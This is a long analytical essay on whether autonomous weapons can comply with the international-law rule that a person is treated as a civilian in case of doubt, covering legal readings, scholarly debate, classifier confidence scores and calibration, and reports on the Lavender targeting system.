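# Autonomous weapons and the rule that a person is treated as a civilian in case of doubt

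## What the doubt rule requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight it. Much of it rests on distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Combatants are, broadly, the members of a party's armed forces, and the enemy may attack them whether or not they are fighting at the time. They gain protection once they are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture. Everyone else is a civilian and is protected from attack "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities, for instance by firing on a patrol.

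These categories are much harder to apply in combat than on paper. Additional Protocol I (AP I), the 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, therefore includes a rule in Article 50(1) for attackers who cannot tell which applies: "In case of doubt whether a person is a civilian ..." More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but the United States has not.

The rule has entered the dispute over autonomous weapons because critics hold that a machine cannot doubt. States have not agreed on a definition of such weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds the same gap in the Pentagon's own plans. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL, offers a widely used definition in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in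 October 2025. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. It strikes when sensor data match a target profile, which is a general pattern such as a shape, a heat signature or a speed and direction of travel.

Close-in weapon systems, already in service on warships, fire on incoming missiles when sensor readings fit a target profile, while a sailor watches and can cancel. Because the targets are missiles, no one has to decide whether they are civilians. That question arises when a weapon's target profile describes a person.

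### Persons, objects and the duty to look

AP I also has a doubt rule for objects. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether a house, a school or another object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. Nasu and Watts (2023), in *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, point out that this rule is much narrower than Article 50(1), which covers every person. Article 52(3) leaves out means of transport and communication facilities, and it concerns only an object's present use.

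The two law professors also stress that an attacker must "presume" in the case of a house but "consider" in the case of a person. The diplomatic conference that drafted AP I chose "consider" deliberately, to avoid confusion with a separate presumption, in Article 45, that certain captured fighters are prisoners of war until a tribunal decides. Several delegates also wanted a text that a soldier could readily understand. Nasu and Watts conclude that Article 50(1) never set up a legal presumption with burdens of proof, and that it asks for little more than an honest decision on the available information. The drafting history supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second, because it leaves open how sure a soldier has to be.

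Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. *2023 DoD Manual Revision – A Commentary on the Amendments* (Boothby, 2023) finds the same wording in a statement that the United Kingdom made on ratifying AP I and describes it as generally accepted. An attacker who is unsure and has time must therefore check again, and the doubt rule applies to any uncertainty that remains. Under this same standard, a drone crew with an hour of fuel must do more to verify a target than a squad under fire.

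### How much doubt is enough

AP I does not define doubt. On the plainest reading, any real doubt bars the attack, because the text does not qualify the word. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject this strict reading in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, but even they concede that both doubt rules treat the absence of doubt as the threshold. Real doubt must mean more than a conceivable possibility, since almost anything is conceivable in war. Nasu and Watts would confine the rule to cases of "mixed indications", where some evidence points towards civilian status and some points away from it.

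The usual objection to barring attacks whenever there is any doubt is practical. A lawyer who has advised on attacks complains, in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, that doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations". Schmitt and Schauss add that states have attacked under some doubt for as long as the principle of distinction has existed, so a total bar would contradict settled practice. This is a strong argument against the most literal reading of the rule, but weaker support for any particular alternative, because states rarely disclose their targeting practice even to allies, as Nasu and Watts note in another context.

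Under the main alternative, a reasonable-attacker standard, doubt triggers the rule only if it would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances and with the same information hesitate to attack. Several states have moved toward this standard. When the United Kingdom ratified AP I in 1998, it declared that it would apply Article 50(1) only if "substantial doubt" remained after an assessment of the information reasonably available, and that the article did not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. According to Nasu and Watts, the Australian and Danish manuals speak of giving a person the benefit of the doubt, and the Norwegian manual weighs the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

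The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a test of reasonable belief in December 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces had sniped at and shelled civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The trial judges held that an attacker must not target a person when it is not reasonable, given the attacker's circumstances and information, to believe that the person is a combatant. To prove the crime, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have held that belief. This standard suits a criminal trial, in which uncertainty favours the accused, but a commander who would be acquitted under it may still have violated Article 50(1).

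The ICRC's formula also depends on the situation. Its 2005 study of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, does not list the doubt rule separately but discusses doubt in the commentary on Rule 6, which covers civilians' loss of protection. The ICRC draws on that rule in its paper on autonomous weapons: in doubtful situations, an attacker must assess the conditions and restraints of the situation and ask "whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack". The attacker therefore needs positive grounds for attacking, beyond a dubious appearance, but does not need to be certain. Whether custom contains the doubt rule matters a great deal for the United States, and for civil wars, to which AP I does not apply. Nasu and Watts regard the point as unsettled.

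Schmitt and Schauss go further and reject a fixed level of certainty. They treat the decision as an assessment of the whole situation that weighs humanitarian considerations against military necessity. They express the relationships between these factors as formulae but warn against applying them mechanically, and they leave it to the reasonable commander to judge when certainty is sufficient. Under any such sliding scale, two attackers with identical evidence about a person may lawfully reach opposite decisions because one has troops in danger and the other does not.

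The sliding scale is hard to reconcile with the text of Article 50(1), which does not mention military advantage. AP I's proportionality rule does weigh advantage against civilian harm, but it concerns bystanders and applies only after the attacker has identified a lawful target. Boothby insists on this order, though he accepts that the expected advantage may affect what counts as a reasonable identification. The sliding scale probably describes how armed forces decide, but practice alone cannot show that it is what the treaty's words require.

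### The American reversal

For years the United States denied that the doubt rule bound it. In the Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, the Department of Defense wrote that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". It argued that a presumption might require more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to hide among civilians. The department did rule out attacks based only on hypothetical or speculative grounds.

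Scholars and members of Congress criticised the passage, and the department reversed it on 31 July 2023. In Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, Caroline Krass, then the department's General Counsel, described the new text as setting out a "legal duty" to presume protection. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) reproduces the main passages, which require commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, but no fixed standard of proof applies. They cannot conclude that someone is a military objective only because he is male and of military age. Commanders who judge in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other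 duties to reduce civilian harm may still attack "even if they have some doubt".

Nasu and Watts object that the manual's presumption goes beyond AP I because it applies from the outset, not only when doubt arises. They are right about when it applies, but the manual's test for overcoming the presumption is looser than the strict reading of Article 50(1). The circumstances it lists as relevant are close to those a reasonable attacker would weigh: the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage expected.

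The revision appears to be still in force in 2026. No withdrawal or newer edition has been found, and the Department of Defense's web page *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* still referred personnel to the manual in August 2026, though without naming the edition. The revision was part of a wider effort to reduce civilian harm. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled the military's programme for preventing and responding to such harm, but that it may be partially restored.

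### Doubt about what?

Article 50(1) covers doubt about whether someone is a civilian. A villager who shoots at soldiers is still a civilian, but has temporarily lost protection. Read literally, then, the article does not cover doubt about whether a known civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. Such doubt is common. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a person digging beside a road who may or may not be planting a bomb. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base, which counts as direct participation if done to help the enemy but not if done for personal gain.

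*Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which Melzer (2009) wrote for the ICRC, requires an attacker who remains in doubt about whether a person is directly participating in hostilities to treat that person as protected. Grimal and Pollard (2020), in *"Embodied AI" and the Direct Participation in Hostilities*, dispute this presumption and favour a case-by-case assessment. They focus on civilian robots, such as a robot medic that returns fire to defend a patient, and argue that the ICRC's approach would sometimes give civilian objects more protection than human combatants receive.

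The argument has less force when the doubt is about a person rather than a robot. An attacker who assesses every case on its facts still needs a default for the cases the facts do not settle. Under both questions, the reason for the default is that a mistake kills someone the law protects. The revised American manual is close to the ICRC on this point, since it bars attack on a presumed civilian unless the information indicates direct participation. But the department defines participation broadly, which narrows the protection the presumption gives, and critics in Congress have called its definition a "global outlier".

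Article 50(1) does not cover doubt about whether a soldier is hors de combat, because the attacker already knows that the soldier is not a civilian. Protection comes from Article 41, which forbids attacks on a person whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat. Article 41 sets no default for doubtful cases, but they can still arise. A soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it, and states disagree on whether a white flag signals surrender or only a wish to talk.

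### A rifle at night

Suppose a soldier with a thermal sight sees a man carrying a rifle near a village at night, with no visible uniform. Schmitt and Schauss discuss a similar case, an armed man walking towards an insurgent camp, who may belong to the group or may be armed only for protection in a lawless area. The missing uniform proves little because, as the Reiss Center on Law and Security notes, members of armed groups often wear none. If the soldier is hidden and in no danger, Article 57 applies first, and the soldier must keep watching.

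If watching reveals nothing more, the strict reading forbids the shot, because the rifle suggests the man is a fighter but the village suggests he is a civilian. The reasonable-attacker standard also forbids it, since a rifle alone is as consistent with a night watchman as with a fighter. The answers can differ when the evidence is stronger but still inconclusive. Suppose someone fired on the soldier's patrol from the man's direction two minutes earlier. The strict reading may still bar the attack, because a villager might have fetched a rifle on hearing the shots, but a reasonable attacker might fire. British commanders would ask whether the remaining doubt was substantial, taking the patrol's safety into account. For American commanders, and for Schmitt and Schauss, the answer would also depend on facts unrelated to the man, such as whether the patrol has cover.

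If the soldier knows the man as a local farmer and sees him raise the rifle towards something in the dark, the man's civilian status is certain, and the doubt is about whether he is participating in hostilities. The ICRC would have the soldier presume that the man is protected, while Grimal and Pollard would have the soldier decide on the facts alone. If the soldier instead sees that the man is wearing an enemy uniform, and the man drops the rifle and kneels, Article 50(1) gives the soldier no reason to hold fire, but Article 41 may, because it protects people who surrender.

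## The argument that machines cannot doubt

Set out in steps, the argument from the doubt rule against autonomous weapons runs as follows:

1. An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must hold back.
2. To hold back when in doubt, an attacker has to register the doubt.
3. A machine cannot register doubt.
4. Therefore, a machine that selects human targets cannot comply with the rule.

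The first premise paraphrases Article 50(1), leaving aside the dispute over how much doubt is enough. The argument depends mainly on the third premise, and people who accept it may mean quite different things. Some mean that a machine has no state of mind that could count as doubt. Others mean that it cannot judge the context that gives an attacker reason to doubt, such as whether a gathering is a funeral or a group of fighters. A separate argument drops the third premise, so it could succeed even if machines doubted as well as people do. It holds that the human user activates the weapon before knowing whom it will strike and so cannot resolve doubts about that person in advance.

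### Who has argued it

Few critics state the third premise outright. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, collects many of their statements to dispute them, and most are about understanding or judgment rather than doubt. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued in 2010 that in a war against fighters without uniforms, an attacker has to understand other people's intentions and likely behaviour. "Humans understand one another in a way that machines cannot," he wrote.

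In November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the best-known text of the campaign for a ban. It cited predictions that fully autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away. In the passages that Heller quotes, the organisation argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities needed to assess a person's intentions. It argued that one way to do this is to understand the person's emotional state, which only a soldier with emotions can do.

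Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was more cautious in a 2013 report. Heyns wrote that war often calls for common sense and an understanding of the intentions behind people's actions, which robots lack. The problem would be worst in counter-insurgency, where fighters can often be identified only by their conduct. But Heyns also accepted that if machines could comply with IHL better than people, states might have a duty to use them. According to an extract in the ICRC's online casebook, there are "strong arguments" for regulating intent or use instead of the weapons themselves.

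In Geneva, the argument became a demand for human judgment. States discuss autonomous weapons there under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts affirmed that human judgment is essential for the use of these weapons to comply with international humanitarian law. The ICRC reports that "context-specific judgement by humans" has since become a common theme in states' commentaries. *Targeting people* (Brehm 2019), a policy note that the British organisation Article 36 published for that year's CCW meeting, came closer to the doubt rule. It raised the issue of doubt about whether a person is a legitimate target, alongside the duty to verify.

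### A state of mind or a way of acting

Article 50(1) does not specify who must be in doubt. The words "in case of doubt" describe a situation, and the rest of the rule sets out how to treat a person in that situation. If the rule depended on what an attacker felt, a soldier convinced that every man in a village was an insurgent could never break it. The reasonable-attacker standard avoids this result because it depends on what would make a reasonable person hesitate. A soldier can therefore break the rule without feeling any doubt. One who does feel doubt complies by not shooting, whatever the reason for not shooting.

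Distinguishing belief from knowledge makes the role of belief clearer. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) starts from the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. A soldier knows that someone is a civilian if the person is one, the soldier believes it, and the soldier has good grounds for believing it. Any of these conditions can be missing. A soldier may mistake a disguised fighter for a civilian. Another may have sufficient evidence that someone is a civilian and still not believe it, perhaps because the enemy could have faked the report or the person might have a rifle under their jacket. A third may assume that a patient of Médecins Sans Frontières must be a civilian and be right only by luck, because the medical charity also treats fighters.

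All three soldiers comply with Article 50(1) if they hold fire, whatever they believe. Belief matters because it affects what they do. Devitt expects a careful soldier who distrusts the evidence to look for more, and warns that a soldier who wrongly comes to believe the person is a fighter may break the law.

Devitt also defines belief by its function, as something that responds to sensory input, represents the world and guides action. In this sense a machine believes something when it acts as though it were true, and it can also be uncertain. One of Devitt's examples is a drone that normally confirms a target through its own image classifier, a human operator and separate intelligence. If the communication links fail, leaving only its own camera and software, the drone may have to withdraw. A drone built to do this detects that it has lost some of its grounds for attack and holds back. If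 the rule is about conduct, the third premise is false of such a machine.

A critic can argue that the drone does not really doubt, because it does not understand the consequences of a mistake. That may be true, but the rule does not require such understanding. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, in which an Afghan girl herding goats circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not shoot her, though an autonomous weapon might lawfully have done so. On that account, something other than the rule in Article 50(1) restrained the soldiers. Heyns similarly wrote in 2016 that a human being should "decide afresh" each time whether to use force, even if a machine would be more accurate. This is a serious moral objection to killing by machine, but it would apply equally where nobody doubted that the target was a soldier.

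Heller disputes that the conclusion follows from the premises. Heller argues that autonomous weapons carry out targeting rules that people have set, and so do not decide anything. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, also holds that they are not agents and merely "execute processes". The ICRC, a leading critic of these weapons, agrees that the legal duties fall on commanders and combatants. The argument is therefore wrong to apply the duty to the machine. A rifle cannot doubt either, and nobody concludes from this that rifles violate Article 50(1). This defeats the argument that a machine breaks the rule because it cannot doubt, but it also places the whole duty on people who may not be watching when the weapon selects someone.

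### The weapons thief

These replies do not refute the argument about context. A drone that withdraws when it loses its links may still miss reasons for doubt when its picture is clear. The ICRC makes the fullest case for this view. Whether the law protects a person depends on status, conduct, intent and causality, and the ICRC argues that assessing these takes judgment about the particular situation.

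The ICRC gives the example of a weapons thief, who is a lawful target if stealing for the enemy but not if stealing for personal gain. Suppose the thief slips out of the base at night with six rifles and loads them into a truck. A target profile based on shape, heat and movement would fit both cases equally well. Telling them apart requires facts that the profile leaves out, such as who is waiting for the truck or whether guards at the base have been selling stock. The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce such assessments to "mathematical formulae or numerical values" and code them into a target profile.

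Heller thinks critics overstate the role of intent. Firing at troops, marking targets and delivering ammunition to the front line all count as direct participation whatever the person's motive. Under the ICRC's guidance, direct participation depends on the objective purpose of an act, not the state of mind of the person doing it. In the thief example, a thief who cares only about money but has agreed to deliver the rifles to an insurgent unit may well be participating, so an attacker does not need to know the thief's motive but still needs to know where the truck is going.

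The ICRC's conclusion is easier to challenge on the point about coding. No programmer could list every sign that separates the two thefts, but a system that learns from examples does not need a list and may respond to patterns that nobody specified. Against learning systems, the ICRC relies more on the argument that using a weapon is "tantamount to blind firing" if users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do. Designers then have to choose between a simple profile that is predictable but insensitive to context and a learned one that may be sensitive to context but is hard to predict. Wood answers that predictability comes in degrees, and that a commander should ask whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission. That is reasonable, but someone still has to show that a given system detects the relevant context.

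A machine's ability to see well does not show that it can doubt. In passages quoted by Heller, the legal scholar Elliot Winter wrote in 2020 that machines observe at least as well as people and recognise things equally well. Heller adds the example of a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy. Yet Wood lists Winter's article among works arguing that machines miss the subtle cues that distinguish civilians from fighters. The two positions are compatible because seeing and judging are different abilities. A thermal camera may pick out a rifle that a soldier would miss, but the image does not show why someone is carrying it.

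### Toy guns and tired soldiers

Human Rights Watch gave the example of two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. Their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier would recognise her fear and the children's game, while a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals.

Heller distinguishes three versions of the case. If the guns are visibly toys, the task is to recognise objects, which machines do well. If the guns look real but the mother shouts something like "put your toys down", the task is to understand speech, and a machine may do better than a soldier who does not know the language. The case requires insight into other people's intentions only if the guns look real and the mother's words are ambiguous. Heller concedes that a human soldier would be better at recognising play in that version.

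But a soldier who has this ability might not use it. Heller asks the reader to imagine a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and is terrified of being killed. Fighters have feigned civilian status for centuries because it deceives people. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it could wait longer and gather more information before firing. This has some legal weight because several of the standards for doubt let attackers consider the danger to their own troops, and that allowance shrinks if only a drone is at risk.

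However, human error does not weaken the argument's third premise. It shows that the rule cannot require perfect detection of doubt, because soldiers could not comply with such a rule, but not that any machine detects doubt well enough. Article 50(1) also does not excuse an attacker because someone else would have done worse. The comparison between humans and machines matters more to whether the weapons should be banned.

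Wood complains that the critics define autonomous weapons too broadly. The usual definition includes guns that shoot down missiles and missiles that home in on radar, and the vast majority of the weapons in use or development attack equipment, not people. This is a fair criticism of the sweeping claim in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable of meeting" the standards of IHL, but it does not apply to an argument limited to machines that select human targets.

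The other complaint is that critics hold machines to a higher standard than the law requires. Courts and commanders judge an attack on the information reasonably available at the time, a principle that dates from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Soldiers clearing a trench must therefore spare some wounded enemies whom a pilot overhead could not recognise as wounded. Wood infers that a weapon with poor sensors may be unlawful in one place and lawful in another. This does limit the first premise, but the commander who chooses the weapon also chooses its sensors, and Article 57 still requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify the target. There is also a case for asking more of machines than of people. Devitt expects evaluators to demand many times the competence of a human operator, because a single fault could recur across hundreds or thousands of weapons.

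### Holding fire by default

The toy-gun case is easier than either side acknowledges. To comply with the doubt rule, a machine only has to hold fire unless there are good grounds for attack. It does not have to work out that the children are playing.

Wood applies this idea directly to Article 50(1). Where fighters wear no uniforms, Wood would have attackers treat each person as a civilian until that person takes a direct part in hostilities. A cautious autonomous weapon would check whether a person is armed and using their weapon in a way that permits attack, for instance by aiming at friendly troops. Lookouts, people who call in mortar strikes by telephone and people who lay roadside bombs can also be participating in hostilities, but they are hard to identify, so a cautious program would spare them unless the evidence was conclusive.

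This reply challenges the second premise and is the best answer to the argument. A system that attacks only when it detects positive signs can hold fire without registering doubt, so a machine that selects human targets could, in principle, comply with the rule. Whether a real one does depends on how reliable the signs are. A farmer who raises a rifle towards a noise in the dark would appear to meet both conditions if the noise came from a patrol, and so might a child with a realistic toy. Commanders would also have a reason to loosen the conditions, since a weapon restricted in this way would usually not attack a person burying a bomb.

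Wood's own hypothetical shows how the signs can fail. An enemy command centre in a city contains soldiers and between five and ten civilians. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone, which recognises uniforms reliably and weapons less reliably, would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that the law permits using the drone and would normally require it instead of the bomb, since fewer civilians would die.

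That may be right about the choice of weapon. But holding fire by default does not protect the cleaner with the mop, because the drone classifies the cleaner as armed and shoots. Wood answers that the commander is attacking the building, so the cleaner's death is incidental, as it would have been with the bomb. If so, Article 50(1) would protect almost no one inside a military building, even from a weapon that targets people individually.

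## Whether a confidence score can stand in for doubt

When a drone mistakes a mop for a rifle, its software has given the category "rifle" a high score. Some lawyers have proposed applying Article 50(1) by treating a low score as doubt, in which case the weapon would hold fire. This approach doesn't require settling whether a machine can doubt, but the score has to measure the right thing accurately.

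### From sensor to strike

A heat camera records heat as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. Software then processes this grid in two stages, which *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes for radar images. Detection finds the parts of the image that may contain a target. Classification then assigns each part to a category, such as "armed" or "unarmed".

The classifier is usually a neural network, a program that engineers train by adjusting its internal settings until its output matches the labels on many example images. The network produces a raw number for each category, then converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1. A person in an image might score 0.9 for "armed" and 0.1 for "unarmed".

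Someone also has to choose a threshold. If it is 0.95, the weapon attacks when the score for "armed" reaches 0.95 and otherwise holds fire. Designers can add a middle band, say from 0.7 to 0.95, in which the system refers the case to a human operator. Referral helps only if the radio link works and the operator has time or information that the machine lacks.

Even a perfectly reliable score of 0.9 for "armed" does not mean a 90 per cent probability that the person is a lawful target, because some civilians, such as night watchmen, also carry rifles. Designers still have to connect what the sensor detects to whether the person may lawfully be attacked.

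### Putting a number on doubt

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), a reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, Schmitt and Thurnher sketched a way to do this. Both taught at the US Naval War College. They accept that the doubt rule applies in full to autonomous weapons and read it as a reasonable-attacker standard. As a rule of thumb, they say the weapon should not attack if a reasonable person with the same information would hold back.

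Schmitt and Thurnher propose algorithms that turn sensor readings into an estimate of how likely the target is to be lawful, with a low estimate counting as doubt. The estimate drops substantially if the sensors detect a figure the size of a child, and rises if the figure is carrying or firing a weapon. If doubt reaches a preset level, the weapon does not attack, and it may break off or ask an operator for guidance.

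Commanders could adjust the permitted level of doubt before launch, raising it where enemy forces have been highly active. Later systems might allow changes during the mission, for instance after reports of displaced civilians in the area. Schmitt and Thurnher call their own examples overly simplistic and expect the algorithms to be very hard to develop.

They add that because a machine need not protect itself, commanders could program it to hold fire until someone fires on it. This is the most convincing part of the proposal because incoming fire is much better evidence about a person than a silhouette is, although a frightened villager might also shoot at a drone. The size sensor helps less, since most people a weapon might mistake for fighters are adults.

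Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that armed forces can express doubt as a probability because it is closely linked to uncertainty. They can then define the level of certainty at which there is no doubt, for example 80 per cent. The level may vary with the situation, the target and the expected harm to others, but it must never fall below 50 per cent, because uncertainty would then outweigh certainty.

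Vestner is largely predicting that armed forces will probably replace the standard of the reasonable commander with statistical certainty, even for some decisions made without AI, and that software will either ignore people's intentions or infer them from behaviour. The ICRC would reject this method altogether, since it holds that nobody can reduce these assessments to numbers. Even someone who accepts the method should question the figures. At 80 per cent certainty, one in five of the people attacked would be a civilian. A soldier who knew that would surely hesitate, and hesitation is the test under the reasonable-attacker standard.

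### The same flag in different places

A probability of 80 per cent also cannot come from the sensor alone. Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians. Its makers might call it 95 per cent accurate. The chance that a flagged person is a fighter still depends on how many fighters there are among the people it scans:

| Fighters among 2,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter |
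|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 400 | 380 | 80 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

With 100 fighters, a flag is no better than a coin toss, because the 1,900 civilians produce as many false alarms as the fighters produce correct ones. With 1,000 fighters, the same flag from the same detector is right 19 times out of 20. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(fighter | flag) = P(flag | fighter) × P(fighter) ÷ [P(flag | fighter) × P(fighter) + P(flag | civilian) × P(civilian)]

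P(fighter | flag) is the probability that a flagged person is a fighter, and P(fighter) is the share of fighters in the population. With 100 fighters among the 2,000 people, P(fighter) is 0.05, so P(fighter | flag) is 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.5. For a flag alone to reach Vestner's 80 per cent, about 350 of the 2,000 people would have to be fighters. In most wars nobody knows how many fighters are in a place, and the number changes as people flee or units move in.

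A commander who knows that an area is full of fighters may reasonably treat the system's flagging of a person there as stronger evidence that the person is a fighter. But Schmitt and Thurnher would also tolerate more doubt on a "hot" battlefield. If the computed likelihood that someone is a fighter already reflects how many fighters are present, lowering the threshold for attack for the same reason counts that fact twice. A lower threshold would need a separate justification, such as danger to friendly troops.

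If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the person, and the two make their mistakes independently, the probability that the person is a fighter rises from 50 to 95 per cent in the place with 100 fighters. A second look through the same camera may repeat the first mistake. The duty to verify targets under Article 57 therefore matters more than the exact threshold. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that a force must use outside sensors where this is feasible and would measurably improve identification.

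### What a threshold implies

Every threshold implies a judgment about how bad it is to kill a civilian by mistake. Suppose that a correct strike is worth B, that killing a civilian costs C, and that holding fire counts as zero. If p is the probability that the person is a lawful target, the average value of attacking is pB − (1 − p)C. Attacking is at least as good as holding fire only if:

p ≥ C ÷ (B + C)

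A threshold of 80 per cent implies that killing a civilian (C) is four times as bad as killing a fighter is useful (B). The ratio of C to B rises to 19 at 95 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. At Vestner's minimum of 50 per cent, C and B are equal.

Whether the law allows such a trade depends on how one reads Article 50(1). On the strict reading it does not, because no military benefit can justify attacking someone whose status is in real doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher, however, include the target's military value among the things a reasonable attacker considers. Suppose a senior commander is worth four times as much as an ordinary fighter. With C unchanged, the threshold for attacking someone who may be that commander falls from 80 to 50 per cent. A civilian who resembles the commander would then have less protection than one who resembles an ordinary fighter.

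That result is hard to accept under a rule about who a person is, and AP I's proportionality rule cannot justify it, because that rule concerns only bystanders. A soldier who fires without complete certainty also accepts some risk of killing a civilian, and the law tolerates reasonable mistakes. This supports using a high threshold to approximate reasonable certainty, but not permitting more mistakes when the target is more valuable.

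### Scores that are wrong

The formulas also assume that p is a true probability, which a network's score may not be. A system is calibrated if its scores match its results, so that it is right in nine out of ten cases it scores at 0.9. Engineers usually check this by grouping cases with similar scores and comparing the average score in each group with the share the system got right. The average gap across the groups is the calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated system.

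*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that good calibration is not enough, because it holds only on average. In the place with 100 fighters among 2,000 people, a system that scored every person 0.05 for "fighter" would be perfectly calibrated but would not help to identify anyone.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as a correct detection. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied infrared drone images in which a person fills on average 0.09 per cent of the picture. A common training method counts a detection as correct only if the box the software draws overlaps enough with the true one. For a person 4 pixels wide and 12 high, a box that is off by two pixels sideways and one vertically fails this test, although it is visibly on the person. Training this way led the detector to give such detections low scores. In the images with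 the least contrast, the method raised the calibration error from 0.069 to 0.076.

Measuring the distance between the boxes gave better results than measuring their overlap. But Zhang and Su also found that placing the same person against a different background changed the score. Their detector only had to find people, which is much easier than telling fighters from civilians.

A confidence score can work much as doubt should when the data are noisy. Rain or distance may make a rifle and a hoe look alike. If the training images include enough blurred rifles and hoes with correct labels, the network learns to give such shapes middling scores, and the weapon does not fire.

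Unfamiliar data are more dangerous. A sharp image may show something that was missing from the training images, such as a farmer carrying an irrigation pipe. Training fixes the boundary between "armed" and "unarmed" only where there were examples. An unfamiliar image may fall far to one side of that boundary and score 0.99. The network cannot give both categories a low score, because the scores must add up to 1. Less obvious changes can also mislead a network. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) warns about differences in how cameras map heat to colours, and about on-screen text that appears in the training images but not in use.

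Lehmann and colleagues measured how badly confidence scores can fail when conditions change. They tested 16 image-recognition models on aerial and satellite pictures, with and without simulated cloud and other disturbances. On two sets of colour images, the calibration error of models trained on satellite or aerial pictures rose from 0.023 in clear conditions to 0.44 under heavy cloud. For models trained on ordinary photographs, it rose from 0.024 to 0.25.

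Under the heaviest cloud, the models were right only 15 per cent of the time on average, but their confidence scores stayed so high that a rule to abstain on low scores rejected almost none of their answers. Rescaling the scores or combining several models did not fix this. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The models classified landscapes rather than people, but a weapon that abstains on low scores would depend on the same kind of rule.

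A system can instead check directly whether an image resembles its training data. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested this for radar target recognition at US Navy and Air Force laboratories in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 copies of a network on simulated radar images of ten target types, with heavy noise added, and examined four copies closely. A separate test flagged an image as unfamiliar if the network represented it very differently from the training images.

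The test flagged every photograph of small objects and every image of random noise as unfamiliar. It did much worse on images of the targets themselves. For one copy of the network, it flagged 92 per cent of the simulated images without added noise, although the network classified 92 per cent of those flagged images correctly. For another copy, it passed about 70 per cent of a set of real radar images as familiar, and the network misclassified almost a quarter of those. A weapon that relied on this test would often hold fire when its classification was correct and often attack when it was wrong. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such flags are not a good proxy for a model's performance.

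A confidence score can stand in for the doubt that comes from blurred or ambiguous data if engineers have tested it in conditions like those of the mission. It is a poor substitute for the doubt a soldier may feel on seeing something strange. Soldiers also misjudge strange things, but they do not have to choose from a fixed list of categories.

### Lavender

The best-known reported use of scores on people in war is Lavender, an Israeli system. It marks people as suspected fighters, but humans approve the strikes, so it is not an autonomous weapon. +972 Magazine (2024) described it on 3 April, drawing on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. The journalist behind the investigation says in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that Lavender rated more than two million people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian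 Islamic Jihad. The army treated everyone above an arbitrary threshold as a member. UPI (2024) reports that Lavender identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets.

Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the software starts with people the army already suspects and looks for others who share their characteristics. These may include being in a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, which many civilians do in a war. Since much of the data is unconfirmed, a high score may mean only that someone resembles people the army already suspects.

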